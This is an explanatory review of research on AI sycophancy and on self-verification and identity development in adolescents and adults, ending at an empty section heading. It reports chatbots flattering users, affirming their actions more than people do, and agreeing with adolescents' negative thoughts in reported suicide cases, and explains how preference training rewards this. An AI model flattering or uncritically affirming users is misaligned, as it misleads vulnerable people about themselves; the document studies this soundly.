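# How sycophantic AI affects users whose self-concept is still forming

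## Sycophancy, self-concept and the two questions

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Early studies looked mainly at factual answers, as when a chatbot drops a correct answer because the user disputes it. Later work also covers conversations in which people talk about themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported taking serious conversations to an AI instead of a person. Many teenagers have not yet settled what they are like or how they want to live. The first question is whether these users reward chatbots that confirm their view of themselves, so that training makes the chatbots more affirming. The second is whether affirmation while they are still trying out an identity makes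 them stop exploring too early.

### Three kinds of affirmation

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot, "I think I'm just not a people person." The chatbot warmly compliments the teenager on being so self-aware, agrees that they sound like someone who finds company draining, and adds that a quiet life with a job done mostly alone would suit them. The reply combines praise, agreement with a self-view and endorsement of a tentative identity, though most readers would call all of it affirming.

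Praise is a positive evaluation of the user or something the user has done. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) sort it by target: the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). They count praise as sycophantic when it exceeds what the contribution's quality and the user's expected ability warrant. In the four models they tested, most of the excess praise was for outcomes, and the most common theme was insight, with the models describing ordinary remarks as unusually perceptive. Complimenting a user's self-awareness after one vague sentence fits that pattern. The users in these tests were fictional, so the results show how models behave but not how the praise affects real people.

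Agreeing with a self-view means accepting a belief the user holds about themselves, such as "I am shy". The belief may be unflattering, and agreeing with it doesn't require complimenting the user.

Endorsing a tentative identity goes further. The chatbot turns the teenager's description into a way of living, including a suitable job. Some people go to chatbots for this kind of support. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice. One non-binary transgender participant explained that affirming resources about identifying as a trans man took a long time to find, and that the search could be disheartening and even expose people to transphobia within the LGBTQ community. Another participant objected that a chatbot tells you what you want to hear, so you may never question your own patterns.

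Praise and agreement are easy to confuse because they coincide when the self-view is positive. If the teenager had written "I'm good with people", agreeing would have been a compliment. When the self-view is negative, praising the teenager's social skills would contradict what the teenager said, while agreeing would confirm a shortcoming. The imagined chatbot does both by praising one trait (self-awareness) and agreeing about another. Agreement can also come without any flattery. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents and conversational AI, notes that in widely reported cases of adolescent suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, the transcripts sometimes include sycophantic agreement with the user's negative thoughts.

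The two behaviours are also largely separate inside the models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded models' internal activity on answers with and without each behaviour and took the average difference as a "direction" for that behaviour. The directions for praise and for agreeing with a user's mistake were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 at every layer (1 would mean identical directions). Adding one direction to a model's activity made the matching behaviour more frequent and barely affected the other. Most of these tests used sums and simple facts, so the result may not carry over to users' beliefs about themselves. Still, a developer who trains a model to flatter less has no reason to assume that it will also agree with users' mistakes less often.

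### What counts as sycophancy toward a person

Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They point out that a reply can be socially sycophantic even if it disagrees with what the user says. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the statement but affirms the writer.

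*ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a test for sycophancy, defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people derive from their self-image. A model preserves face when it affirms the self-image a person desires or avoids challenging it. But a teenager may want to be sociable and believe they are not. Agreeing with that belief confirms their current self-image and damages the one they want, so a strict reading of the definition would not count the agreement as sycophancy.

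Specialists also disagree about which behaviours count as sycophantic. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's positions or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with checkable claims, 12 covered open praise of the user's traits, and one covered subtler deference to those traits. They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Behaviours toward the person averaged 1.15 when explicit and 0.14, almost neutral, when implicit. A user's statement that "I'm just not a people person" is hard to place in this scheme because it is both a position and a description of the user. A measure built for either category could miss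 what happens when a chatbot agrees with it.

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. These figures reflect expert opinion and don't measure how much of the behaviour the training causes. In the usual form of preference learning, a paid rater or an ordinary user sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The main model then generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people pick the agreeable reply somewhat more often than its accuracy warrants, the reward model learns to score agreeable replies higher, and the main model becomes more agreeable even if nobody intended it to flatter users.

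### Self-concept and the reasons people seek feedback

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that AI sycophancy acts mainly on the user's self-concept because the conversation has no audience. When one person flatters another in a meeting, bystanders can endorse the compliment or ridicule it. A teenager talking to an AI alone has no bystanders to do either. The argument rests on theory, not an experiment, but it is a reason to consider research on the self here.

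A self-concept is the set of beliefs a person holds about themselves, and a self-view is one of those beliefs. Self-certainty is how confident the person is in a self-view. The teenager's "I think" suggests low self-certainty, but "just" may be a sign that the belief is becoming fixed.

Psychologists distinguish three motives for seeking feedback about oneself:

- **Self-enhancement** is seeking positive feedback whether or not it fits one's self-views. It would lead the teenager to hope for "I bet people like you more than you realise."
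- **Self-verification** is seeking feedback that confirms existing self-views, including negative ones. The social psychologist William Swann proposed the theory in 1981. On his account, stable self-views help people predict how others will treat them, so confirmation reassures even when it is unpleasant. The teenager would hope for "Yes, that sounds like you."
- **Self-assessment** is seeking accurate feedback in order to reduce uncertainty about oneself. The teenager would welcome a question, perhaps about whether all company is tiring or only large groups at school.

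Someone with a favourable self-view will prefer affirming feedback whether the motive is self-enhancement or self-verification. An experiment in which people like an affirming chatbot therefore can't show, by itself, which motive explains the preference. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated affirming replies more highly after discussing a conflict in which they might have been at fault. People who wanted to feel good about themselves would do that, and so would people who already believed they were decent and wanted that belief confirmed.

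When people are sure of a self-view, they tend to want it confirmed (self-verification) more than they want to be flattered (self-enhancement). People seeking accurate self-knowledge (self-assessment) tend to focus on the self-views they are unsure of. A teenager with an unsettled self-concept might therefore care less than a settled adult about confirmation and more about finding out what they are like. If that holds in conversations with chatbots, the users who seem most exposed to affirmation would want it least.

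### Exploration, commitment and the four statuses

Self-views describe what a person is like. In the tradition that began with the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, identity also includes what the person has chosen to do and stand for. Erikson saw gaining a sense of identity as the central task of adolescence. *Age Patterns in Dual‐Cycle Identity Processes and Their Associations With Life Satisfaction* (Weller, de Moor and Klimstra, 2025) quotes his definition of identity as an "accrued confidence" that one's inner sameness over time matches the sameness of one's meaning for others. By this definition, a young person's identity depends partly on how others respond to them, and some of those responses now come from chatbots.

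The psychologist James Marcia made Erikson's account measurable by separating two processes, exploration and commitment. Exploration is actively considering alternative identities, such as careers, beliefs or relationships. Commitment is choosing one and keeping to it. Marcia defined four identity statuses by whether a person has explored, committed, done both or done neither.

| | Commitment | No commitment yet |
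|---|---|---|
| **Exploration** | **Achievement:** a 24-year-old who tried teaching and laboratory work, then chose nursing and means to stay | **Moratorium:** a 20-year-old raised in one religion who is attending another's services and reading its critics, undecided |
| **No exploration** | **Foreclosure:** an 18-year-old who will join the family firm and has never considered anything else | **Diffusion:** a 16-year-old with no idea what to do after school and no interest in looking |

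The fear is that affirming chatbots move people out of moratorium too soon. Marcia's grid doesn't classify such cases clearly. Suppose someone explores for a month, hears from a chatbot that the first option suits them, and stops. They have explored a little and then committed, which a strict researcher might call foreclosure and a lenient one might call achievement.

Later researchers measure the processes by degree. *Identity Statuses throughout Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood* (Verschueren, Rassart and colleagues, 2017) used a questionnaire with five scales. Exploration in breadth is comparing several options, and commitment making is choosing one. Exploration in depth is examining a choice already made, and identification with commitment is feeling that the choice fits. Ruminative exploration is worrying over the same questions without resolving them, and one item for it is about finding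 it hard to stop thinking about the direction of one's life.

Among 7,906 Flemish people aged 14 to 30, the researchers found achievement, foreclosure and moratorium in 15 to 16% each. Diffusion split into a carefree group (13%) and a troubled group that ruminated (14%), and the remaining 26% scored in the middle on everything. Earlier studies cited by Verschueren and colleagues link foreclosure, like achievement, to high self-esteem and well-being, and moratorium to more anxiety and depressive symptoms. So ending exploration is not harmful in itself, and it might be a relief for someone caught in rumination. Anyone who says that affirmation ends exploration "too early" needs to explain what more exploration would have brought.

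### Whose self-concept is still forming

Adolescents are the most obvious group whose self-concept is still forming, but the group also includes many people in their twenties, a period the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett named emerging adulthood. In the model that Weller and colleagues use, a person may reconsider an old commitment, discard it and start comparing options again at any age. They discuss marriage, parenthood and retirement as changes that can prompt new identity work. Migration and divorce plausibly do the same, since each can remove the work, community or relationship around which someone had built a commitment. In Weller and colleagues' UK sample of 3,869 people aged 18 to 97, reported exploration was lower at older ages until late adulthood, so an unsettled identity is more common among the young.

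Age is a weak proxy for identity status. In the Flemish data, the average age of the groups ranged from 17.2 years in carefree diffusion to 19.1 in foreclosure, while ages within each group typically varied by more than three years either side of the average. Status and age shared about 3% of their variation. A chatbot company can therefore learn little from a birth date about whether a particular 17-year-old is exploring, has already decided or has yet to begin.

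### The two questions as chains of claims

The claim that users with unsettled self-concepts push models toward affirmation has several links, and each could fail separately.

1. People who are unsure of a self-view want feedback that confirms it. Researchers can test this by measuring self-certainty and then offering a choice between confirming, flattering and accurate feedback.
2. They carry that wish into conversations with chatbots and rate confirming replies above better ones. A test needs replies that differ in agreement and match in warmth and quality.
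3. Their ratings, or ratings from people like them, enter preference training in large enough numbers for the reward model to learn the pattern. Developers hold the data that would show this.
4. The trained model then agrees with self-views more than it did before. Researchers can compare versions of a model from before and after training.
5. The extra agreement raises users' demand for agreement, which feeds the next round of ratings. Without this link, training produces one shift toward affirmation and no loop.

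The claim that affirmation cuts exploration short runs through the user instead.

1. A user tells a chatbot about a tentative identity while still exploring. Chat logs can show how often this happens.
2. The chatbot endorses the identity where it could have asked about it or left it open.
3. The user treats the endorsement as evidence and becomes more certain. Researchers can measure self-certainty before and after the exchange.
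4. Greater certainty leads the user to consider fewer alternatives. Only repeated measurement over weeks or months can establish this.
5. Exploration ends before it has done its work, so that the resulting commitment fits worse or breaks sooner than it otherwise would have. Testing this takes years and a comparison group.

The step from certainty to less exploration is the most disputable, because endorsement could make a person feel accepted enough to explore further. The trans participant in *I had nobody to turn to* described a search that had been discouraging without affirmation, and an endorsing reply might help someone in that position keep exploring.

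Either claim could also be true without the other. Chatbots could cut exploration short even if teenagers' ratings had nothing to do with how the chatbots became affirming, and a training loop could exist without changing how anyone's identity develops. The claims also concern different kinds of affirmation. The training claim is mainly about agreement with users' self-views, and the exploration claim about endorsement of their tentative identities. Praise is easier to spot and count, but evidence about it does not settle either claim.

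No known study tests either chain from end to end. The evidence for the links comes from separate fields that seldom cite one another. Swann's successors study feedback preferences, Marcia's study how identities develop, and machine-learning researchers study reward models. Research on how people use computers has an older interest in the self, but *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers from that field, traces it largely to Goffman's work on self-presentation, Sherry Turkle's on online identities and Michel Foucault's on care of the self. One exception is *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI help with reframing negative thoughts, which cites Swann's theory. Because of this separation, a laboratory study of feedback may measure self-certainty but not exploration, an identity survey may measure exploration but not the replies people received, and a chatbot experiment may record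 every reply but not how settled the user's self-concept was beforehand.

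## Self-verification experiments with adults

William Swann and his colleagues separated self-verification from self-enhancement by studying adults who think badly of themselves. Criticism confirms these people's view of themselves, so if they choose it over praise, they must want something besides compliments. Most participants were American university students, and none used a chatbot.

### Why people might want confirmation that hurts

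On Swann's account, people form self-views by noticing how others treat them. As the evidence builds up, they become more certain of these views and start using them to predict what will happen and decide what to do. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, give two reasons why people then protect their self-views. The first is epistemic. A woman who has long believed she is bad with money may wonder what else she has wrong about herself if a new colleague tells her she handles it well. The second is pragmatic. She is safest with people who see her as she sees herself, because the colleague may put her in charge of a budget and be disappointed, and someone who thinks even less of her than she does may talk down to her.

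Confirming a person's self-view may even do some good. *The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) describes a clinical study in which therapists built warm relationships with patients and then gave them feedback that matched their self-views. Some of it was harsh, including "depressed" and "thought disordered". Two weeks later, these patients had higher self-esteem and functioned better than patients who received no feedback. The comparison can't show whether the benefit came from confirmation or from getting any feedback at all.

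### Choosing the critic

Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham (1992) used a short questionnaire to find college students with symptoms of depression. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) summarises the results. These students preferred to meet people who had evaluated them unfavourably, and wanted friends and dating partners to see them in a relatively negative way. In one experiment, students received praise or criticism, reported how they felt, and then chose what feedback to get next. Those with negative self-views felt happy after praise and upset after criticism, but still asked for more criticism.

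Giesler and colleagues used clinical interviews to identify people with major depression, because critics had objected that a questionnaire picks up mild unhappiness and that people with real depression might want praise more. They told each participant that two graduate students were writing personality profiles of them, and that there was time to read only one. Participants saw a favourable summary and an unfavourable one, then chose which profile to read. Among people with high self-esteem, 25% chose the unfavourable profile, compared with 64% of those with low self-esteem and 82% of those with depression.

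In 1992, Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi tested whether people choose a critic only to avoid a favorable evaluator they expect to disappoint. They also offered students an unrelated task that involved neither evaluator, but depressed students still preferred to meet the critic. In a follow-up, mildly depressed people were more likely to ask about their weaknesses after praise than after criticism, which suggests that the praise had unsettled them.

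Swann, Pelham and Krull asked whether people without depression do the same about their particular faults. Most people have some faults. In a survey of 486 undergraduates, 65% of those with very high self-esteem named at least one weakness among five attributes, including intelligence, sport and social skills, and 80% of those with very low self-esteem named at least one strength.

In the main experiment, women students filled in questionnaires, and an experimenter typed their answers into a computer that supposedly analysed their personalities. The women ranked the five attributes by how much they wanted feedback on each. For each attribute, they also chose two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three of the questions invited praise ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and the other three invited criticism.

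The main analysis covered 20 women who rated themselves clearly high on one attribute and clearly low on another. Half of them ranked their best attribute first among those they wanted to hear about, and only 5% ranked their worst first. On average, 1.30 of their two questions invited praise when the topic was their best attribute, compared with 0.75 when it was their worst, so most of their questions about their worst attribute invited criticism.

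A later experiment in the series set the two motives against each other. Twenty-six students met three strangers and then received invented evaluations attributed to them. One stranger praised the student's best attribute, and 85% of students preferred that person to either of the others. Of the other two, one agreed that the student's worst attribute was poor and the other praised it. Sixteen students preferred the critic and ten preferred the flatterer, but the strength of their preferences fell just short of statistical significance.

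### First reactions and second thoughts

Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) had people talk into a tape recorder while they chose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. Ashokkumar and Swann quote some of the recordings in *The Saboteur Within*. People with negative self-views liked the praise at first but then began to doubt it. One liked the favourable evaluation but thought the unfavourable evaluator "seems to know more about me". Another said the unfavourable evaluator "better reflects my own view of myself, from experience". Swann and his co-authors concluded from these remarks that epistemic reasons best explained why people with negative self-views chose unfavourable evaluators.

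The recordings fit a simple explanation based on timing. A person can enjoy praise as soon as they notice it is positive, but to judge whether it fits, they must also recall their self-view and compare the praise with it. Someone who can't make that comparison would therefore be expected to choose praise.

Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested this in 1990 by rushing some participants' choice of partner and making others rehearse a phone number while they chose. According to Hixon and Swann (1993), only people with attention to spare chose partners who saw them as they saw themselves. The others chose favourable evaluators, even when those evaluators thought better of them than they thought of themselves. Once the distraction ended, Swann reports, people with negative self-views switched to the critical evaluator. The reversal suggests that the same person can want praise and, a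 few minutes later, an evaluation that matches their self-view. Being asked twice may also have contributed, since people who have to choose again may suspect that their first answer was wrong.

Swann adds a later phase in which people weigh the pros and cons of each option and may override the wish for confirmation. Someone might accept that a critic is right and still not want to spend an hour with them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can attribute a choice of praise to either a first reaction or careful calculation unless they say beforehand which phase they are measuring.

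### The case for self-enhancement

Supporters of self-enhancement believe the wish to think well of oneself is the stronger motive, and they have a great deal of evidence. People credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. They expect their futures to be better than average and think they are less biased than others. Some of Swann's own findings also support this view. When distracted, people choose praise regardless of how they see themselves. People with low self-esteem would rather hear about their strengths, and those who ask for criticism feel bad when they get it.

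Gregg (2008), in *Is identity per se irrelevant?*, calls the evidence for self-verification weak and circumstantial. A man who believes he is dull has reason to think that anyone who calls him fascinating is a poor judge of people, so he may choose the critic to get better information rather than to confirm his view of himself. The remark that the critic "seems to know more about me" fits this explanation as well as it fits Swann's.

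Swann and colleagues reply that people also seek confirming answers when they are not choosing between judges, as in the computer experiment. But a woman who thinks she is bad at sport might ask about her problems because she expects a more informative answer. The two explanations lead to different predictions about chatbots. A user who wants a good judge should lose interest in a chatbot's agreement after learning that it agrees with everyone, but a user who wants confirmation might not.

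*Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) estimates that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. Both self-enhancement and self-verification would lead these people to prefer praise, so a study that doesn't measure self-views can't separate the two motives. Reviewers had often treated a 1993 article by Constantine Sedikides as decisive evidence for self-enhancement, but only one of its six studies measured self-views, and in that study the two motives had almost equal effects. Sedikides and Gregg (2008) themselves warn that people may evaluate themselves flatteringly for reasons other than a wish to feel superior.

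### Effect sizes by type of outcome

Kwang and Swann pooled the studies that had measured self-views and could test both self-enhancement and self-verification. The self-enhancement effect reflects how strongly people with positive self-views and people with negative self-views prefer praise over criticism, averaged across the two groups. The self-verification effect reflects how much stronger that preference is in the group with positive self-views. If 90% of confident people and 60% of unconfident people choose praise, there is a self-verification effect even though most people in both groups want praise. The review therefore tests a weaker claim than the one that made the theory famous, which is that people with negative self-views prefer criticism.

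The table gives average effects as correlations (r), where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship.

| Outcome | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements, such as how accurate the feedback seems | 38 | .18 | .30 |
| Feelings after the feedback | 25 | .29 | .13 |
| Seeking feedback or choosing an evaluator | 19 | .22 | .25 |
| Relationship quality, higher risk of rejection | 10 | .31 | .08 |
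| Relationship quality, lower risk of rejection | 5 | .05 | .19 |

People's feelings depended on how favourable the feedback was, while their judgements of it depended more on whether it matched their self-view. This difference can appear within one experiment. In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) gave favourable or unfavourable feedback to people with positive or negative self-concepts. According to Kwang and Swann's figures for the 98 participants, the match between feedback and self-view affected how accurate the feedback seemed (r = .28) but had no effect on negative mood.

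The two motives are much closer in strength for feedback seeking. Kwang and Swann report that self-verification was significantly stronger there, but their calculation counts each of the 1,624 participants as a separate measurement of the difference, even though each study measured it only once. If each of the 19 studies is counted as one measurement instead, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −.15 to .09, so either motive could be stronger. After the same correction, self-enhancement is still stronger for feelings, but it is uncertain whether self-verification is stronger for judgements.

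The results also depended on how researchers measured people's preferences. Self-verification was stronger than self-enhancement (.32 against .11) when people had to choose which feedback to see, but weaker (.27 against .41) when they rated how much they wanted each kind. Much of the second gap comes from one study of 76 people with an unusually large effect.

Other laboratories have found self-verification too. Swann co-authored ten of the 19 studies of feedback seeking. Eight of the other nine also found an effect in the predicted direction, and the ninth, with 148 participants, found none. Many of the samples were small, and all the studies predate psychology's move toward larger samples and preregistered analyses. The effect in the think-aloud study, one of the best known, was only .13, about the same as its self-enhancement effect.

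In *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues suspected that people don't report their feelings accurately. About 150 students at Berkeley and Harvard gave a speech in a simulated job interview, and two interviewers either smiled and praised them or frowned and criticised them. Students reported feeling worse after criticism regardless of their self-esteem, but their blood pressure after criticism rose more if they had higher self-esteem. In students with low self-esteem, blood pressure tended to rise more after praise than after criticism, though this difference was marginal. Harvard students with low self-esteem also made more creative collages after criticism. A person who says a compliment felt good may therefore still have found it stressful.

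### Dating and married couples

Studies of couples show what people want from someone whose opinion they live with, whereas laboratory participants choose between strangers they may never see again. *Embracing the Bitter "Truth"* found that married people who saw themselves negatively felt more committed to a spouse who shared that low opinion than to one who admired them. A 1994 study by Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon compared married and dating couples. Dating participants felt closer to partners who thought well of them (r = .19), whether or not that opinion matched their self-view. Married participants felt closer to partners whose opinion matched their self-view (r = .30), and a favourable opinion in itself made no difference.

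Kwang and Swann explain the contrast by the risk of rejection. Criticism from a new partner may mean that the relationship is about to end. Spouses have usually made a commitment, so one can call the other disorganised without suggesting that they want to leave, and exaggerated praise may make the other worry about living up to it. In Rudich and Vallacher's experiment with 50 participants, the unfavourable evaluator also seemed likely to reject the participant, and the usual pattern reversed, with a self-verification effect of −.62.

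But some studies of married people point the other way. In three of them, people were more satisfied the more favourably their spouse saw them (r between .30 and .60), and a match with their self-view had no benefit. Kwang and Swann put these studies in the higher-risk group because the studies measured qualities such as warmth, or a person's overall worth, and a spouse's low opinion on those could threaten even a marriage. That is reasonable, but it makes the contrast depend partly on how the reviewers sorted the studies. The findings are also correlations, and an unhappy marriage may change how people judge both themselves and their partners.

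A partner who agrees with a person's self-view can also make it harder for others to change. Swann describes an experiment in which he and Predmore gave one member of each couple feedback that contradicted their self-view. People changed their self-view less if they were sitting with a partner who saw them as they saw themselves, and this held for both positive and negative self-views. A chatbot that agrees with a user might have a similar effect when a friend or teacher challenges the user's self-view, though the experiment involved people who already had a close relationship.

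### How firmly people must hold the self-view

The theory predicts self-verification only for self-views held with some confidence. Someone who has barely begun to think of themselves as shy doesn't yet rely on that belief and loses little if it is wrong. In the computer experiment, the preference for criticism appeared only when a woman rated her worst attribute as clearly poor. The full sample included women whose "worst" attribute was fairly good, and on average these 42 women divided their questions about it evenly between praise and criticism. Swann and colleagues infer that the wish for praise weakens self-verification when people hold a negative self-view only tentatively.

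That experiment varied how negative the self-view was, which is related to certainty but isn't the same thing. A person can be completely sure that they are average at sport. In the depression study, the depressed and low self-esteem groups had about equally negative self-views. Swann suggests that more of the depressed group chose criticism (82% versus 64%) because they were more convinced of their worthlessness, but the study didn't test that explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

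Researchers have also measured certainty more directly. Swann cites several studies, including one he published with Brett Pelham in 1994, as evidence that people are especially likely to verify self-views they hold firmly. Kwang and Swann's review includes an experiment by Kraus and Chen that separated people with high and low certainty, but the reviewers had enough data only for the high-certainty group. Their averages therefore don't show how much weaker self-verification is when people are unsure.

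In a 1984 experiment by Swann and Robin Ely, people talked with a partner whose expectations conflicted with their self-view. Those who were certain of their self-view resisted the partner's expectations, while those who were uncertain tended to give way if the partner was confident. For a young user with a tentative self-view, the greater risk may be that they adopt a chatbot's confident description of them without having wanted it to confirm anything.

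### What the experiments predict for chatbots

Users who tap a thumbs-up right after reading a reply resemble the distracted participants in the 1990 study. They have noticed that the reply is pleasant but may not have compared it with what they believe about themselves. Quick ratings should therefore favour praise, even from users with negative self-views. Users deciding whether to keep using a chatbot over several months have time to make that comparison, so they should prefer one that agrees with their self-view. The two predictions differ only where the self-view is negative, but this could affect most users, since most people have at least one weakness they might bring up.

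A developer who trained a model only on quick ratings would mostly teach it to praise. To learn about self-verification, the developer would need choices made more slowly or a record of which users came back. Kwang and Swann's review found a gap between choices and ratings, so asking people to choose between two replies might also reveal more self-verification than asking for a score. Paid raters are a poor source of either choices or scores, since they usually judge replies to someone else's message, which don't bear on how the raters see themselves.

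Some features of chatbots should strengthen the wish for agreement. A chatbot doesn't end the relationship, so its criticism carries little threat of rejection, and a user might accept from the first day criticism that someone in a dating relationship would resent. Seeking criticism from other people can also make them want to leave, a risk that chatbot users don't face. Swann, Pelham and Krull followed 48 pairs of college roommates for a semester and found that the more unfavourable feedback students sought, the less their roommates wanted to keep living with them.

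Other features of chatbots should weaken the drive to self-verify. The pragmatic reason for self-verification largely disappears, because a chatbot that overestimates someone won't give them a job they can't do. The epistemic reason remains only if the user thinks the chatbot knows enough to judge them. Ashokkumar and Swann describe research in which people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone else when they thought of it as being about one act rather than their character. A chatbot that praised specific things users had done might therefore please them without contradicting their self-view, leaving them less reason to look for agreement.

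The prediction about long-term use is much weaker for users who are unsure of themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann place the first signs of self-verification in mid-childhood, citing *Feedback Seeking in Children and Adolescents*, so young users may well want confirmation of their settled self-views. For self-views they are still forming, the adult experiments give little reason to expect them to prefer agreement to praise, however long they use the chatbot.

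## Self-verification experiments with children and teenagers

Self-verification theory is about firmly held self-views, and children have had less time to become sure of theirs. They start judging their overall worth as people only in late childhood, and self-esteem is least stable then and in early adolescence. Researchers have mostly tested young people with the methods Swann used with adults, but with invented evaluations from other children instead of from adults. The results depend a good deal on the choice the children were given.

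### Asking for criticism at 12 and 17

In one of the two experiments in *Feedback Seeking in Children and Adolescents*, 132 seventh graders in Pennsylvania, aged about 12, rated themselves on schoolwork, sport, arts and crafts, social acceptance, appearance and overall worth. Researchers told them that pupils at another school had read their questionnaires and answered questions about them. For each topic, the children chose three of six questions whose answers they wanted to read. Half the questions invited praise and half invited criticism, such as "Why do you think this person might get a poor report card?" A child with no preference would choose 1.5 praise questions on average.

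The researchers also gave the questions about overall worth to 293 eleventh graders, aged about 17, near Washington, D.C. The table compares the fifth of pupils who rated themselves highest on each topic with the fifth who rated themselves lowest.

| Topic and age | Average self-rating of the lowest fifth (scale of 1 to 4) | Praise questions chosen by the highest fifth | Praise questions chosen by the lowest fifth |
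|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork, 12 | 2.01 | 2.03 | 1.13 |
| Sport, 12 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Arts and crafts, 12 | 1.83 | 2.21 | 1.43 |
| Social acceptance, 12 | 2.29 | 2.42 | 1.73 |
| Appearance, 12 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 1.28 |
| Overall worth, 12 | 2.21 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| Overall worth, 17 | 1.99 | 2.26 | 1.18 |

Pupils with high self-ratings preferred praise on every topic. Pupils with low self-ratings did not, but they reliably preferred criticism only about schoolwork at age 12 and overall worth at age 17. Even in those cases, they typically chose about two questions inviting criticism and one inviting praise. The 39 older pupils who scored above a questionnaire's cut-off for depression favoured criticism more, choosing an average of 1.05 questions inviting praise, compared with 1.93 among the rest.

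The clearest result comes from 46 of the younger children who rated themselves well on one topic and very poorly on another. On average, they chose 2.02 praise questions about their best topic and 1.17 about their worst, and both averages differed reliably from 1.5. The feedback these children asked for depended on how they saw themselves in that area, not on a general preference for praise or criticism.

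Pupils with low overall self-worth preferred criticism at 17 but not at 12. The researchers suggested that the younger group's self-views weren't negative enough, but there may be no real age difference, because the two averages, 1.37 and 1.18, differ by about as much as would be expected by chance in groups of 27 and 61. The older pupils were also choosing questions for a study that might never take place, so they had less reason to worry about reading the answers.

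A child might also ask about a bad report card to learn how to improve the next one. Adults rarely gave self-improvement as a reason when they thought aloud about their choices, but the researchers point out that it may matter more to children. In the table, the children who felt worst about their appearance rated themselves lower than those who felt worst about schoolwork, yet they asked for slightly less criticism. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, it may be because a 12-year-old can do more about grades than about looks.

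### Choosing someone to spend the day with

In *Children's Peer Selection*, Cassidy, Aikins and Chernoff had children choose a companion instead. They told 91 seventh graders that pupils from another school had written evaluations of them, and that each seventh grader might spend a day playing games with one of these pupils. Each child then chose between a pupil who thought the child was good at something, such as sport, and one who thought the child was bad at it.

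All 44 children with a positive self-view in that area chose the admirer, as did 27 of the 36 with a negative self-view. The other nine chose the critic. Children with a negative self-view were more interested in meeting the critic than children with a positive one were (3.33 against 1.75 on a seven-point scale), but they were more interested still in meeting the admirer (4.92).

Children also chose between an admirer who praised something they believed they were good at and one who praised something they believed they were bad at. Of the 36 children, 33 preferred the first. Self-enhancement doesn't explain this well, because both admirers were complimentary and praise for a weakness would have added something new. A simpler explanation is that a child who dislikes sport doesn't want to spend the day with someone who expects them to be good at it.

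The researchers adapted the task for 83 third graders, aged eight or nine. Two identical puppets described a child with the participant's name, one favourably and one unfavourably. The participant then said which puppet they would like to play with if the puppets were real children. All 43 children with a positive self-view in the area described chose the favourable puppet. Of the 18 with a negative self-view, 11 chose the unfavourable one.

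Eleven of the 18 third graders, who were eight or nine, chose the critic. Cassidy and colleagues conclude that these children, like adults, preferred to be seen as they saw themselves. That conclusion is too strong, since 18 coin tosses would often give a split at least as uneven. The difference between the third graders and the seventh graders, who were about 13, is harder to attribute to chance, since only nine of the 36 seventh graders chose the critic. But the two groups also did different tasks. The seventh graders thought they might really meet the person they chose, while the third graders were talking about puppets.

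If the difference reflects age, the researchers suspect that 13-year-olds are so conscious of their peers that any peer's opinion seems to affect whether they will be accepted. They compare this with college students who think they are unattractive but still want the person they are dating to find them attractive. On this account, self-verification is present in young children, recedes for a few years and returns in late adolescence. Testing this would require giving the same task to several age groups.

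The third graders' explanations suggest that some of their self-views could easily shift. When children with negative self-views chose the unfavourable puppet, about 70% of the reasons they gave were that its description was accurate. One child said it was "kinda right" about their schoolwork. But accuracy was also the most common reason for choosing the favourable puppet, at 40%, even though the children who chose it had rated themselves poorly in that area on a questionnaire. They may have been unsure what they were like and accepted a kind description as true once they heard it, or they may have found it easier to call praise accurate than to admit they liked it.

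Only four of 80 seventh graders and eight of 83 third graders chose someone who thought badly of them as a whole person. In both groups, these children had more symptoms of depression than the others. The seventh graders among them also reported more rejection by their mothers, and the third graders felt less secure with theirs. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that choosing such a person is more a sign of distress in children than a common way of confirming a self-view.

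These results are hard to reconcile with the question-choosing experiment unless wanting to read about a weakness differs from wanting to spend time with someone who dwells on it. Both experiments involved seventh graders and made-up opinions attributed to pupils at another school. Children tended to prefer criticism of their worst topic when choosing what to read, but an admirer when choosing whom to meet. This may be because a child who already thinks you are bad at games could snub you in person, while a written answer can't.

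### After winning a popularity contest

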